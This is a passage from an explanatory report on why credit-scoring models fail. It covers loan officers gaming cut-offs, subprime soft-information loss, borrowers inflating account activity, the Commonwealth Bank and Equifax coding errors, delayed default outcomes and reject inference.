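The gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Extra attempts were clearly associated with more defaults only at the rating where they could turn a refusal into a loan, a pattern that is hard to explain by honest corrections.

The changes fit the same explanation. Defaults were higher when the officer made the attempts in quick succession, and when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or living costs. Increases in income or assets made no clear difference to defaults. An officer needs a document to support a higher income, but can lower the customer's recorded debts by leaving out a debt.

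About 35,400 loan applications failed at the first attempt, and some 5,600 of them (nearly 16%) had passed by the last. Some of these probably passed because of honest corrections. Across all loans, an increase from one attempt to 2.6 raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The average default rate was 2.5%.

This causes smaller, more gradual losses than model errors in a housing crisis. If officers pushed 1,000 of the illustrative lender's loans past the cut-off, and these defaulted 2.3 percentage points more often than other loans with the same rating, the lender would have 23 more defaults and lose another $92,000. The 37% error cost it $940,000. But the extra defaults would be among borderline customers, on whom a lender makes the least profit.

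False entries can also damage the next model. Suppose 1,000 customers with low debts default at a rate of 4%, and officers falsely record low debts for another 200 customers, who have high debts and default at a rate of 10%. The lender's files then contain 60 defaults among 1,200 customers recorded as having low debts. A model trained on those files gives all of them a PD of 5%, which is too high for the customers whose debts were recorded correctly and half the true rate for the others.

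The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored them all, and this record would have exposed the practice. Most officers did not know the record existed, and the risk department rarely used it. The bank checked documents for a random sample of loans, but a payslip does not show whether a debt has been left out. A monthly report could have listed, for each officer, the number of attempts, the time between them and the share of failed first attempts that ended in a loan.

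Such a report would become less useful once officers knew about it, because they could enter a false figure the first time. Experienced officers may already have been doing something like this. Their loans defaulted more often even after the researchers allowed for the number of attempts, perhaps because they needed fewer tries to find figures that worked. To catch this, a bank can look for an unusual number of first ratings just inside the cut-off. Berg and colleagues found no such cluster, so most first entries at this bank were probably honest. Other banks may differ, especially if their officers' bonuses depend on repayment.

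### Mortgage lenders and the facts that investors could not see

A model can go wrong even if nobody enters a false figure. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with a poor credit record, from 1997 to 2006. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

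The researchers distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information is anything an outsider can verify, such as a credit score or a loan-to-value ratio (LTV). Soft information is what a lender learns by asking questions, for example that an applicant may soon lose their job or that a valuer has inflated the price of the home. Investors cannot verify soft information, so they pay the same price for a loan whether or not the lender has gathered any.

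Suppose checking an applicant closely costs $200, one applicant in ten is a bad risk, and each bad risk costs whoever holds the loan $10,000. A lender that keeps all its loans saves an average of $1,000 per applicant by checking. If it expects to sell 30% of its loans but cannot tell which, its share of that saving is $700, and checking is still worthwhile. If it expects to sell 85%, its share is only $150, so it stops checking.

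Borrowers with the same credit score can default at different rates depending on how carefully the lender checks applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores and loan-to-value ratios, but 90 have a 5% chance of default and ten have a 50% chance. A lender that finds and refuses the ten has an expected default rate of 5%, while one that does not check and lends to all 100 has a rate of 9.5%. A model trained on the first lender's loans would understate the second lender's defaults by 47%, even though every recorded fact is correct.

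Nobody can observe soft information directly, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs that lenders were using less of it. If a lender sets interest rates partly on what it learns in conversation, two people with the same credit score and LTV will often pay different rates. Score and LTV explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among people with the same credit score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600, where soft information is most valuable, as for higher scores.

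Predictions of default got worse over the period. The researchers fitted a logistic regression on loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within 24 months on later loans. Among 2004 loans, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. House prices were still rising at the time, so a fall in prices cannot explain this error. Lenders might also have relied more on credit scores because the scores had improved, but better scores should not have made the predictions worse.

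It can explain part of the later ones. The table shows how far, in percentage points, three versions of the model understated the default rate.

| Version of the model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Fitted on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| The same, with the actual later change in house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues conclude that about half of the error remains after they account for house prices. The share is 59% for 2005 loans and 40% for 2006 loans, measured against the error left after they added newer loans to the training data. As a share of the original model's error, it is about a third for 2005 loans and about a quarter for 2006 loans.

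Even this remainder may not all come from a loss of soft information. The house prices were averages for whole states, which hide large differences between towns, and the model did not include unemployment. But two comparisons support the soft-information explanation. Soft information matters more for loans with little documentation of the borrower's income and assets, and from 2003 onwards the errors were larger for these loans than for fully documented loans in mostly the same areas. When the researchers tested the method on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in loan sales, the average error was close to zero.

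These figures come from the 2009 draft. The published article, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reaches the same conclusion and adds that interest rates became worse at predicting default as loan sales grew. That fits the theory, because an interest rate that depends only on the credit score and LTV no longer reflects the lender's private knowledge. Loan sales still explain only part of the models' failure, given the errors that Kiefer and Mayock found after 2008.

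Professional users of such models were slow to adjust. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%, but not until November 2007, after the prices of securities backed by subprime loans had fallen sharply. Rajan and colleagues also found that the protection built into the safest mortgage bonds from 2005 and 2006 had little relation to the size of the model's errors for the loans behind them. If the rating agencies had foreseen the defaults, the bonds with the worst loans should have had the most protection.

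The episode also weakens the case for training on many different years, because including loans made before lenders changed their behaviour makes a model underestimate the risk of new ones. Adding the most recent years reduced the errors in the table above, but Rajan and colleagues warn that going further back is likely to make this underestimate worse.

A lender or investor could have noticed the change well before the defaults. As soon as the lender makes the loans, either can calculate how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and LTV explain, and this share rose especially fast after 2000. The lender can also log applicants whom staff refuse although the model would have approved them. If these refusals become rarer while loan sales grow, staff have probably stopped looking beyond the score. Later, the lender can compare defaults on the loans it sold with defaults on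 similar loans it kept.

### Banks whose models set their own capital requirements

Banks have another reason to prefer low estimates of risk. Regulators require them to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The international Basel II rules let some banks calculate the required amount from their own PD models. A lower PD generally reduces that amount, so the bank can lend more with the same capital.

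Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders' behaviour can undermine rules of this kind. If a regulator relies on a model fitted before lenders changed how they choose borrowers, a bank that follows the rules exactly will still hold too little capital. The researchers inferred this from the mortgage data and did not test any bank's capital model.

A bank can get a low figure without falsifying anything, because several versions of a model can be defensible. A version trained on calm years will usually give lower PDs than one that includes a recession. A bank that builds five versions and submits the one with the lowest PDs is acting much like a loan officer who makes five attempts. A similar record would expose this if it listed every version the bank built, the PDs each one produced and why the bank chose the final one. Supervisors can also compare the PDs with later default rates, though only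 after the loans have had time to go bad.

### Borrowers who learned how to raise their limits

Customers can influence a model too, if they can work out what it measures. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, describe how this happens in Kenya, where 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers. One author spent nine months among lenders and startups in Nairobi in 2025 and conducted 32 interviews.

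A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank said that the bank had used account transactions to set credit limits. Customers who understood that more transactions led to a higher limit could make more of them. Someone who moves 10,000 shillings in and out of an account ten times has a turnover of 100,000 shillings but no more money than before.

The bank responded by limiting how much a customer could gain through account activity. It now takes 85% of a customer's final score from the credit bureau and 15% from its own internal score. If both scores ran from 0 to 100 and a customer inflated the internal one by 40 points, the final score would rise by only 6. The bank also lends less than it thinks the customer can afford, for example 1,000 shillings to someone who could afford 1,500.

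Because of these limits, the bank now gives little weight even to genuine account activity and depends more on the credit bureaus, whose data several people in the study considered incomplete. Checking where the money goes would be a more precise defence. Repeated payments to and from the same person, or a high turnover with a balance that never grows, suggest that the customer is repeatedly moving the same money through the account.

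Account turnover may be a poor guide to repayment even when nobody is manipulating it. A startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot based its first model mainly on customers' turnover over the previous six months. It expected customers with high turnover to repay small loans easily, but only about 20% of the loans were repaid. The company said these customers often borrowed from five or six lenders at once and did not much mind the small penalties for paying late.

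Moonshot also raises the risk that borrowers will repay small loans only to qualify for a large one. Suppose a lender starts a customer on 500 shillings (about $4) and doubles the limit after each repayment. The customer repays five loans, then borrows 16,000 shillings and disappears. Only one loan in six (17%) has defaulted, but 16,000 of the 31,500 shillings lent (51%) is unpaid. A lender that reports only the number of defaults will miss most of the damage, so it should also report defaults by value and by how recently it raised the customer's limit.

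To catch organized fraud, Moonshot flags as suspicious any phone used for 20 applications in ten days under four different numbers. Mwesigwa and colleagues object that many poorer and rural Kenyans share phones, so such a rule can count against honest people the lender claims to serve. A lender could test this by lending small amounts to some flagged applicants and seeing how many repay.

The evidence on borrowers is weaker than the evidence on loan officers and mortgage lenders. It comes mainly from a few people in the industry describing their own systems, and the study does not measure how many customers inflated their accounts or how much the lenders lost. The study does show that lenders take the problem seriously enough to redesign their scoring.

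Borrowers also respond to the consequences of default. In November 2022, the Kenyan government launched the Hustler Fund, which offers small digital loans through banks and phone companies. An engineering manager at one of the phone companies told the researchers that existing scoring models would have excluded most of the population, so the Fund set aside some of their usual warning signs, including gambling and account turnover. The Fund also did not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, and the president said so publicly.

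The manager put repayment at well below 40%, against about 60% for mobile loans in general, and a civil rights group reported a default rate of 68.3%. Some of the difference was to be expected, because the Fund deliberately lent to people whom others refused. Its architects had also removed information from the scoring and a penalty for default at the same time, so no one can tell how much each change contributed to the defaults. A lender can avoid this confusion by recording each change to its model or penalties and the effect it expects on defaults, and by trying the change on a small group first.

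### Models used for the wrong loans

Staff can also misuse a model without intending to cheat, by applying it to a product or group of customers it was not built for. Sometimes a lender has little choice. Mwesigwa and colleagues mention a phone-based credit product in an East African country that lacked suitable data, so its developers used data from another country in the region. A consultant who had built early models for a Kenyan bank described starting with rules based on experts' hypotheses, and called the method "guesswork, but expert guesswork". Both are reasonable ways to begin if the lender keeps the first loans small and replaces the borrowed data or the guesses once it has results.

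It is easier to overlook the difference between new and existing customers. Kenyan lenders use application models for people they have never lent to and behavioural models for people whose repayments they have already seen. They judge both by the Gini coefficient, which is another way of stating the AUC:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

A data scientist at a large bank considered a Gini coefficient of 0.6 good for a behavioural model but accepted 0.3 for an application model, because there is so little data on new customers. These figures correspond to AUCs of 0.8 and 0.65. A lender that used its behavioural model on new customers could therefore not expect it to rank them as accurately as it ranked regular customers.

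A product manager at another bank complained that scorecards with Ginis of 0.80 to 0.85 still led to default rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues suggest that Ginis this high should normally produce default rates of 3% to 6%. But default rates also depend on who applies and where the lender sets the cut-off, so they can't be inferred from a Gini or an AUC alone. The bank may also have measured the Gini on customers it knew well and then used the scorecard on less familiar people, though this is unclear from the interviews.

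An average over the whole loan book can hide this kind of misuse. Suppose the illustrative lender makes 9,000 of its 10,000 loans to long-standing customers, who default at the predicted rate of 4%. The model also gives the other 1,000 borrowers, who come from a price-comparison website, an average PD of 4%, but 12% of them default. The lender then has 480 defaults instead of 400. A rate of 4.8% might pass for a slightly bad year, but the new customers are defaulting three times as often as predicted. Each of their loans earns a margin of $250 but loses an average of $480 to defaults, so the 1,000 loans cost the lender $230,000.

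To see this, the lender has to record where each application came from and which model scored it, and then report defaults separately for each group. It also needs a list of the products and customers each model is for. One of the Kenyan banks had at least 25 models, with a separate scorecard for each product. With this list, the lender's system can flag a website application on the day it arrives, because no model on the list covers that kind of customer.

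## Faults in data and code that run unnoticed

A credit model can fail even when the economy is calm and nobody is trying to influence it. The formula may be correct, but a wrong number replaces the right one somewhere between the application form and the decision. The system usually keeps running because the wrong number is plausible for a real applicant.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
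| Missing field filled with zero | The system cannot read a rent of $1,200 and records $0 | The applicant seems to have $1,200 more to spare each month |
| Changed unit | A data supplier starts sending yearly income instead of monthly | An income of $3,000 a month becomes $36,000 |
| Changed code | Job code 3 used to mean "employed" and now means "unemployed" | The model treats unemployed people as employed |
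| Late data feed | The credit bureau's file is three weeks old | A loan that the applicant took out last week is missing |
| Live calculation differs from development | Developers used average income over a year, but the live system uses the latest month | Someone who has just had a bonus looks richer than they are |
| Supplier's unannounced update | A new version of a credit score gives most people 20 more points | The old cut-off lets in people whom the lender used to refuse |

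Testing the model again on its original data would reveal none of these faults, because the error is in what reaches the live model.

Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds of default for every $100 of monthly debt payments. If a fault records payments of $490 as $0, the log-odds fall by 0.49, and an applicant with a true PD of 6.35% gets a PD of 4%. This error is as large as the one in the faulty loan book, but it affects only the applicants whose data went wrong. The model ranks them ahead of people who are safer, and adjusting the constant would not correct the ranking.

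Lenders probably notice faults that make applicants look too risky sooner than faults that make them look too safe, because people complain when they are refused a loan. A customer who gets a loan by mistake has little reason to report it.

### The Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator

The clearest documented case involves an automated system that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced in July 2011 to assess applications for personal overdrafts, which let customers spend more than they have in their accounts. The system included a serviceability calculator, which works out whether an applicant can afford the debt. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates consumer lending, describes what went wrong in *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016).

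Because of a programming error, the calculator replaced some applicants' declared housing costs with $0. It also replaced their declared living costs with a benchmark, which was sometimes much lower. An invented applicant shows the effect:

| Per month | Declared by the applicant | Used by the faulty calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$3,000 | A$3,000 |
| Housing costs | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Living costs | A$1,600 | A$1,200 |
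| Payments on other debts | A$300 | A$300 |
| Left over | −A$200 | A$1,500 |

This person cannot cover their existing costs but seems to have A$1,500 to spare. ASIC found that the bank had approved some such applicants, whose declared expenses were greater than their declared income.

The error lasted until September 2015. Over those four years, the bank approved overdrafts for 9,577 people it should have refused and set limits too high for another 1,152, or about seven wrong decisions a day. The bank agreed to write off about A$2.5 million in balances and paid A$180,000 in penalties, though under Australian law paying them was not an admission of guilt.

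The data fault led Commonwealth Bank to approve customers wrongly and lose an average of about A$233 for each affected customer in write-offs. This figure does not show how many of them defaulted, or how much of the loss came from customers who could not pay. The bank told customers that it was writing off any outstanding debt associated with the error, so the total includes balances that some people would have repaid. It may also leave out debts that the bank had written off in the normal way before it found the fault.

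A lender can lose money through a flawed algorithm even if every borrower repays. ASIC (2016) found that Nimble, an Australian payday lender, had relied on algorithms that did not properly take applicants' finances into account. Nimble agreed to refund more than A$1.5 million to over 7,000 customers. ASIC did not attribute the problem to a coding fault or report any credit losses.

A 2018 public inquiry into Australian banks revealed details of how the Commonwealth Bank found its error. According to The New Daily's *Royal Commission* (2018), the bank's existing checks on samples of its lending decisions missed the problem. A new manager found it while reviewing the overdraft business. The bank corrected the error 18 days after becoming aware of it and reported it to ASIC that November. ASIC says the report followed one of the regulator's own surveillance exercises, so the regulator may deserve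 some of the credit.

Clive van Horen, the executive who gave evidence, said the bank had several controls that it would normally expect to catch such an error (Mandurah Mail, *CBA took 4 years to discover program error*). The error affected only 1.8% of the bank's overdraft customers, and three-quarters of the overdrafts were for less than A$500. The business was also growing quickly, from 120,000 customers in 2011 to 550,000 in 2014, so a few extra approvals a day would not have stood out.

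Responsibility for data remained weak after the bank fixed the calculator. In October 2016, a committee that included the chief executive found that data management "continues to be underfunded and lacks enforcing sponsorship". Other data management committees were not getting enough members to attend.

The calculator worked alongside the scoring model and, as far as the descriptions show, only compared income with expenses. Some definitions of a model cover only methods that use statistics or another theory to produce an estimate. A bank using such a definition could monitor its PDs closely but leave the calculator off its list of models, even though either tool can lead it to approve a bad loan. Listing every automated step that can change a credit decision is safer.

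### Equifax's wrong credit scores

A lender can also receive wrong data from outside. On 17 March 2022, the American credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that the company had put "test code" into the live system. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one.

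Suppose a model counts missed payments over the past 24 months, and the fixed date is 1 December 2021. A customer who missed a payment in February 2020 applies for a loan in April 2022. That payment is 26 months old and should no longer count, but the faulty code calculates its age as 22 months and lowers the score. A payment missed in January 2022 falls after the fixed date, so the code might leave it out and make the score too high.

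Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low. For 139,000 of them, the error was 25 points or more. Suppose every 20 points on a score doubles or halves the odds of default. A score 25 points too low then makes a borrower with a true PD of 4% look like one with a PD of 9%. The illustrative lender, which breaks even at 6.25%, would refuse this borrower and lose an expected profit of $90. If the score were 25 points too high, the lender would approve a borrower with a true PD of 9%, whose expected default loss of about $360 exceeds the $250 margin.

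The CFPB's findings concern harm to consumers, who may have received worse terms, and do not show credit losses for lenders. Lenders may have had such losses, because the known errors could include scores that were too high. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports a proposed settlement for about 4 million people whose scores were wrong, far more than the 600,000 in Equifax's analysis. Many of the other errors were probably small. In August 2026, lawyers asked a court to approve the $100 million deal. Equifax denies liability.

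Equifax noticed the problem much faster than the Commonwealth Bank had. It began investigating after five days and had fully fixed the code by 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax had notified lenders by the summer of 2022 and offered to reimburse them for correcting customers' interest rates. A lender that relied entirely on its supplier could have used the wrong scores for the full three weeks and learned of them only months later.

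Another Equifax coding error that March duplicated debts in 46,400 people's credit files. These were disputed debts that had gone to collection, so a model that counted such debts could count the same one twice. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up, it found another 10,000 duplicates, some dating back to January 2020.

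### Checks that do not depend on defaults

A lender that waited for defaults might never notice a fault like the Commonwealth Bank's. Suppose 1.8% of the illustrative lender's 10,000 loans go to people it should have refused, and 20% of those 180 borrowers default. Total defaults rise from 400 to about 429. Chance alone commonly moves the total by 20, so the increase would look like a slightly bad year, although it would cost the lender about $115,000. The fault would show much more clearly in the inputs and decisions, which are available on the day of the application. Commenting on the case, ASIC's deputy chairman, Peter Kell, said that automated decisions especially need ongoing monitoring to ensure that information enters the system correctly.

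**Range and missing-value alarms.** A range alarm flags values outside set limits, such as a monthly income of $36,000. It would not have helped the Commonwealth Bank, because housing costs of $0 are normal for people who own their homes outright or live with their parents. The bank needed an alarm that flags an unusual number of zeros.

Suppose 10% of applicants really have no housing costs, and the fault affects another 1.8%. On a day with 400 applications, there would be about 47 zeros instead of 40, and chance commonly moves the number by 6. Over a month with 12,000 applications, there would be 216 extra zeros, and chance would explain only about 33. The alarm would therefore work within a month, provided that the bank knew the normal share. It could not have learned this from the new system if the fault was there from the start. (The population stability index, covered under "Statistics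 that show a model is failing", measures wider changes in the mix of applicants.)

It is simpler to compare the figures on the application form with those the calculator used. A single case in which the applicant declared rent and the calculator used $0 is enough to show that something is wrong. A computer can make this comparison for every application. The Commonwealth Bank must have kept the declared figures in some form, because it later worked out which customers it should have refused. This check could have exposed the error within days of the July 2011 launch.

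Each day, an employee takes 20 approved applications and works out each decision by hand from what the customer declared. If 1.8% of approvals are faulty, the chance of finding at least one in a day is 1 − 0.982<sup>20</sup>, or about 30%. After ten working days and 200 applications, it is about 97%.

The bank's sample checks still missed the error for four years. The checkers seem more likely to have accepted the figures already in the calculator than to have checked too few overdrafts, because a single random sample of 250 would have had a 99% chance of including an affected customer. An employee who starts with housing costs of $0 will get the same wrong answer as the machine, so the recalculation is useful only if the employee goes back to the form or, better still, to the customer's documents.

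**Fixed test applicants.** The lender invents some applicants, works out the right decision for each, and runs them through the live system every day and after every change to the code. The system should always refuse the invented applicant in the table above. If it approves that applicant, the lender knows about the fault before it affects many real customers.

This method can miss faults that affect only certain applicants, as the Commonwealth Bank's did, because the tests will pass if none of them triggers the error. The lender needs test applicants with many combinations of housing, income and debts, and should add a new test applicant whenever it finds a fault. It also needs to test its corrections. iTnews' *CBA admits it took years to fix a code problem* describes a separate billing error at the same bank that charged some business customers 33.94% interest instead of about 16%. The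 bank took years to change the code, then another year to fix the problem completely. ASIC's *CBA to pay $7 million court penalty for overcharged interest* (2021) puts the total overcharge at more than A$2.2 million.

Comparing approval rates before and after a release works well for detecting large faults. If an update gave every applicant housing costs of $0, the approval rate would jump on the first day. The Commonwealth Bank's error was much smaller. If the bank should have approved 600 of every 1,000 applicants, an error in 1.8% of approvals would have raised the number to 611. An advertising campaign could easily change the rate by more than that, and in July 2011 the bank was also replacing its whole process.

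The lender can avoid this difficulty by running the old and new versions on the same applications before release. Any difference in decisions must then come from the system, because the applicants are the same. Staff can check why the decision changed for each of the 11 extra approvals per 1,000. This comparison would probably have exposed the Australian error, because the old process had presumably used people's real housing costs.

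Equifax agreed to similar precautions in its settlement with Pennsylvania. It will review the code and test results before making live any change that could lower people's credit scores, with a change advisory board taking part where appropriate. It also agreed to train staff to keep test systems separate from live ones. These controls directly address the cause of the 2022 error, but the settlement contains no evidence of how well they work.

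A lender can check the data it buys even though it cannot inspect the supplier's code. Equifax says that the 2022 error changed scores and some of the figures used to calculate them, but not the information in credit reports. A lender that bought both the figures and the reports could have counted the recent missed payments in a few reports each day and compared its counts with Equifax's. Lenders can also require suppliers to announce changes in advance, and can record which version of a score they used for each loan. The section "Who must report, who can stop a model, and what supervisors ask" covers supervisors' expectations for models that banks buy.

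After fixing a fault, the lender still has to correct its records. Otherwise false zeros can distort the next model it trains on those records, as loan officers' false entries can.

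## Why the losses show late: delayed and missing repayment outcomes

Checks on inputs can expose a data fault within days. When a predicted probability of default (PD) is too low for other reasons, the lender often has no clear evidence until borrowers stop paying. Defaults take time to appear, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The cost of waiting

The outcome lag is the time between granting a loan and knowing whether it defaulted. A lender that measures default over 24 months cannot finish counting the defaults among its January 2025 loans until January 2027, and it keeps lending with the same model in the meantime.

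In the illustrative loan book, the 37% error adds about $78,000 in unplanned losses with each month of lending.

| Fault found after | Loans made with the faulty model | Unplanned losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,500 | $0.24m |
| 12 months | 10,000 | $0.94m |
| 18 months | 15,000 | $1.41m |
| 24 months | 20,000 | $1.88m |

Most of these losses are still to come when the lender finds the fault, because many of the loans are too young to have defaulted. The table also assumes steady lending. If lending grew by 10% a month, 18 months would cost about $3.6 million.

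Defaults alone could not reveal the fault within three months. If the first payment on a loan granted on 1 January is due on 1 February, the loan cannot be 90 days late until early May. Even then, few defaults will have occurred. The first three months of lending will eventually produce 100 defaults if the model is correct and 159 if it is faulty. When a tenth of them have occurred, the lender sees 16 defaults instead of 10. Such a small count often varies by 3 through chance, so the difference justifies a closer look but not much more. When half have occurred, the lender sees 79 instead of 50, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

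Counting borrowers who miss one of their first three payments gives an earlier warning. It is a rougher one, since some people simply forget a payment and others pay for a year before losing their job. The lender also has to check how well early missed payments predicted defaults in the past, and that link can drift too. (Methods that need no repayment data are under "Statistics that show a model is failing".)

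### How growth hides bad loans

A lender that grows quickly always has many loans that have had no time to default. Suppose loans last two years and a fifth of defaults come in the first year. For simplicity, the lender makes each year's loans on 1 January. In the year before the table starts, it made 10,000 loans with a 4% default rate.

| Year | New loans | Share of them that will default | Defaults this year as a share of all loans | First-year defaults among new loans |
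|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 60,000 | 6.35% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 60,000 | 6.35% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

In year 2, new loans are a quarter more likely to default than before, yet the overall default rate falls. In year 3, the overall rate returns to 2.0%, although that year's new loans will default more often than the lender's break-even rate of 6.25%. The overall rate jumps only in year 4, when growth stops and the large group of loans made in year 3 reaches the age at which most defaults happen.

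Vintage analysis avoids this by following each year's loans separately and comparing them at the same age, as in the last column. By the end of year 2, the lender has 200 first-year defaults among its new loans, 40 more than the previous vintage would predict. Chance alone would commonly produce a difference of only about 13. This warning comes two years before the overall rate jumps.

The comparison can also help find the cause. A recession tends to raise defaults in every vintage starting in the same calendar month, while a fault in a new model affects only the loans made after its launch.

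Vintages differed sharply in the American housing crisis. Kent (2009), in *Recent findings on vintage analysis*, reports that the share of mortgages at least 30 days late was close to 10% for loans from 2005 to 2007, and above 10% for two of those three years. A few years later, rising loan volume obscured delinquency and loss rates in car lending, according to Benhart, an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks (Banking Exchange, *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC*).

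Growth has misled supervisors as well as lenders. FDIC OIG (2004), the inspector general's office at the American deposit insurer, reviewed ten failed banks and found that they had typically expanded rapidly in a risky type of lending and looked strong because their loans were "not sufficiently aged to show losses". One of them, BestBank in Colorado, increased its credit card lending from $42 million to $314 million in about two years. An outside contractor also made late accounts appear up to date, which delayed recognition of $134 million in losses. Vintage analysis would not have caught this, because it relies on accurate payment records.

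Treasury OIG's *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004) covers seven other failures. At three of them, the institution's apparent profitability delayed the supervisors' response. Some institutions were rated satisfactory at one examination and were close to insolvency at the next. NextBank, which marketed its credit cards solely through the internet (OCC, 2002), had set aside too little for loan losses and cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $259 million. Both reviews attribute the failures mainly to bad management and risky lending, and neither singles out scoring models. They are still good evidence that growth can hide losses, whatever the cause.

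### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender can eventually count the defaults among its loans, but it cannot count how many of the people it refused would have defaulted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data on 390,644 applications to LendingClub in 2012. The company granted 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) defaulted, and refused the other 337,277 applications. The default rate among all applicants would be 2.2% if everyone it refused would have repaid, and 88.6% if none of them would have. The outcomes alone cannot narrow this range, so any more precise figure depends on an assumption about the people LendingClub refused.

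A model trained only on approved customers can be badly wrong about everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people with a past missed payment apply to the illustrative lender. Staff phone them and approve only the 200 who have a relative willing to help with payments, without recording the reason. Of those 200, 4% default, whereas 15% of the other 800 would have defaulted.

The lender's data now contain 200 people with a missed payment, of whom 4% defaulted, the same rate as for other customers. A new model trained on these data assigns no extra risk to a missed payment. If the lender then drops the telephone calls and approves all 1,000 applicants with a missed payment, 128 of them default. The loans earn a margin of $250,000 and lose $512,000.

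As in the subprime example, the bias came from soft information. The problem is smaller when a lender decides only on recorded facts, and a logistic regression of the right form may then need no correction. However, the regression still has to extend a pattern from approved customers to people unlike any of them.

The best recent evidence on the size of the problem comes from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. It approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) found that 66% of this group fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind. Most of its refusals were therefore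 right, but a model trained only on its customers would have had few examples of the applicants most likely to default.

Missing outcomes distort the testing of a model even more than its training. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on previously approved customers predicted that 1.4% of newly approved loans would go bad, but 21% did. The customers in the test had already passed an earlier version of the model, so even a poor model would have approved few bad risks.

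### Estimating the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build a model. In one version, called parcelling, the lender groups people by predicted probability of default and assumes a higher default rate for the refused members of each group. If 10% of approved customers in a group defaulted, the lender might assume 15% for the refused applicants and mark that share of them, chosen at random, as defaulters. Another version, reweighting, gives more weight to approved customers who resemble refused applicants, without adding invented outcomes.

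Kozodoi and colleagues tested such methods on Monedo's random sample, where the true outcomes were known. The last column shows the average share of bad loans when the lender approves the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume that all would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
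| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last method is the researchers' own. It leaves out refused applicants who are very unlike the approved customers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, because they add little. It then labels only the remaining applicants whose predicted risk is especially high or low. The researchers estimate that the method adds $2.97 in profit on a $375 loan with an LGD of 50%.

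They gained far more from using estimated outcomes to test a model. Their method takes each refused applicant's PD from an existing model and uses it to draw an outcome at random. Of 100 refused applicants with a PD of 30%, about 30 count as defaulters in each draw. The method repeats the draw many times and averages the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. The researchers estimated that choosing a better approval rate this way raised profit by $29.27 per loan. Three of the five researchers were employed at Monedo when they did the work, and the team designed both winning methods, so an independent test would be valuable.

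The method is also partly circular, since the estimated outcomes come from a model that may itself be wrong. If the model's PDs are too low for refused applicants, the method will count too few of them as defaulters. Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the PDs in their simulation and still got better estimates than by ignoring refused applicants. This is a good reason to use the method, but an estimated default is still weaker evidence than an observed one.

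Statisticians can in theory correct for unrecorded reasons behind approvals if they have a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts default but had no influence on approval once the outcome and the other recorded facts are taken into account. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either. The reason, which applies to most lenders, is that a competent lender uses every fact that helps predict default, so any fact useful for the correction has probably already influenced approvals.

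Specialists still disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a debate between those who think any benefit is pure chance and those who expect moderate gains. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* finds a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on measures that account for refused applicants. The Monedo results suggest that careful methods bring modest gains and show that crude ones can do real harm.

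**Loans from other lenders.** Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have records of whether they repaid. Real repayments are better evidence than the bureau scores in the table above, which are predictions. But the people who found another lender are probably safer than those who did not. Suppose 300 of 1,000 refused applicants get a loan elsewhere and 8% of them default, while 20% of the other 700 would have defaulted. The default rate in the bureau's records is 8%, but the rate for the whole group would have been 16.4%. The other loan may also have differed in size or price from the one the bank refused, and some lenders do not report to bureaus.

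### Approving some applicants at random

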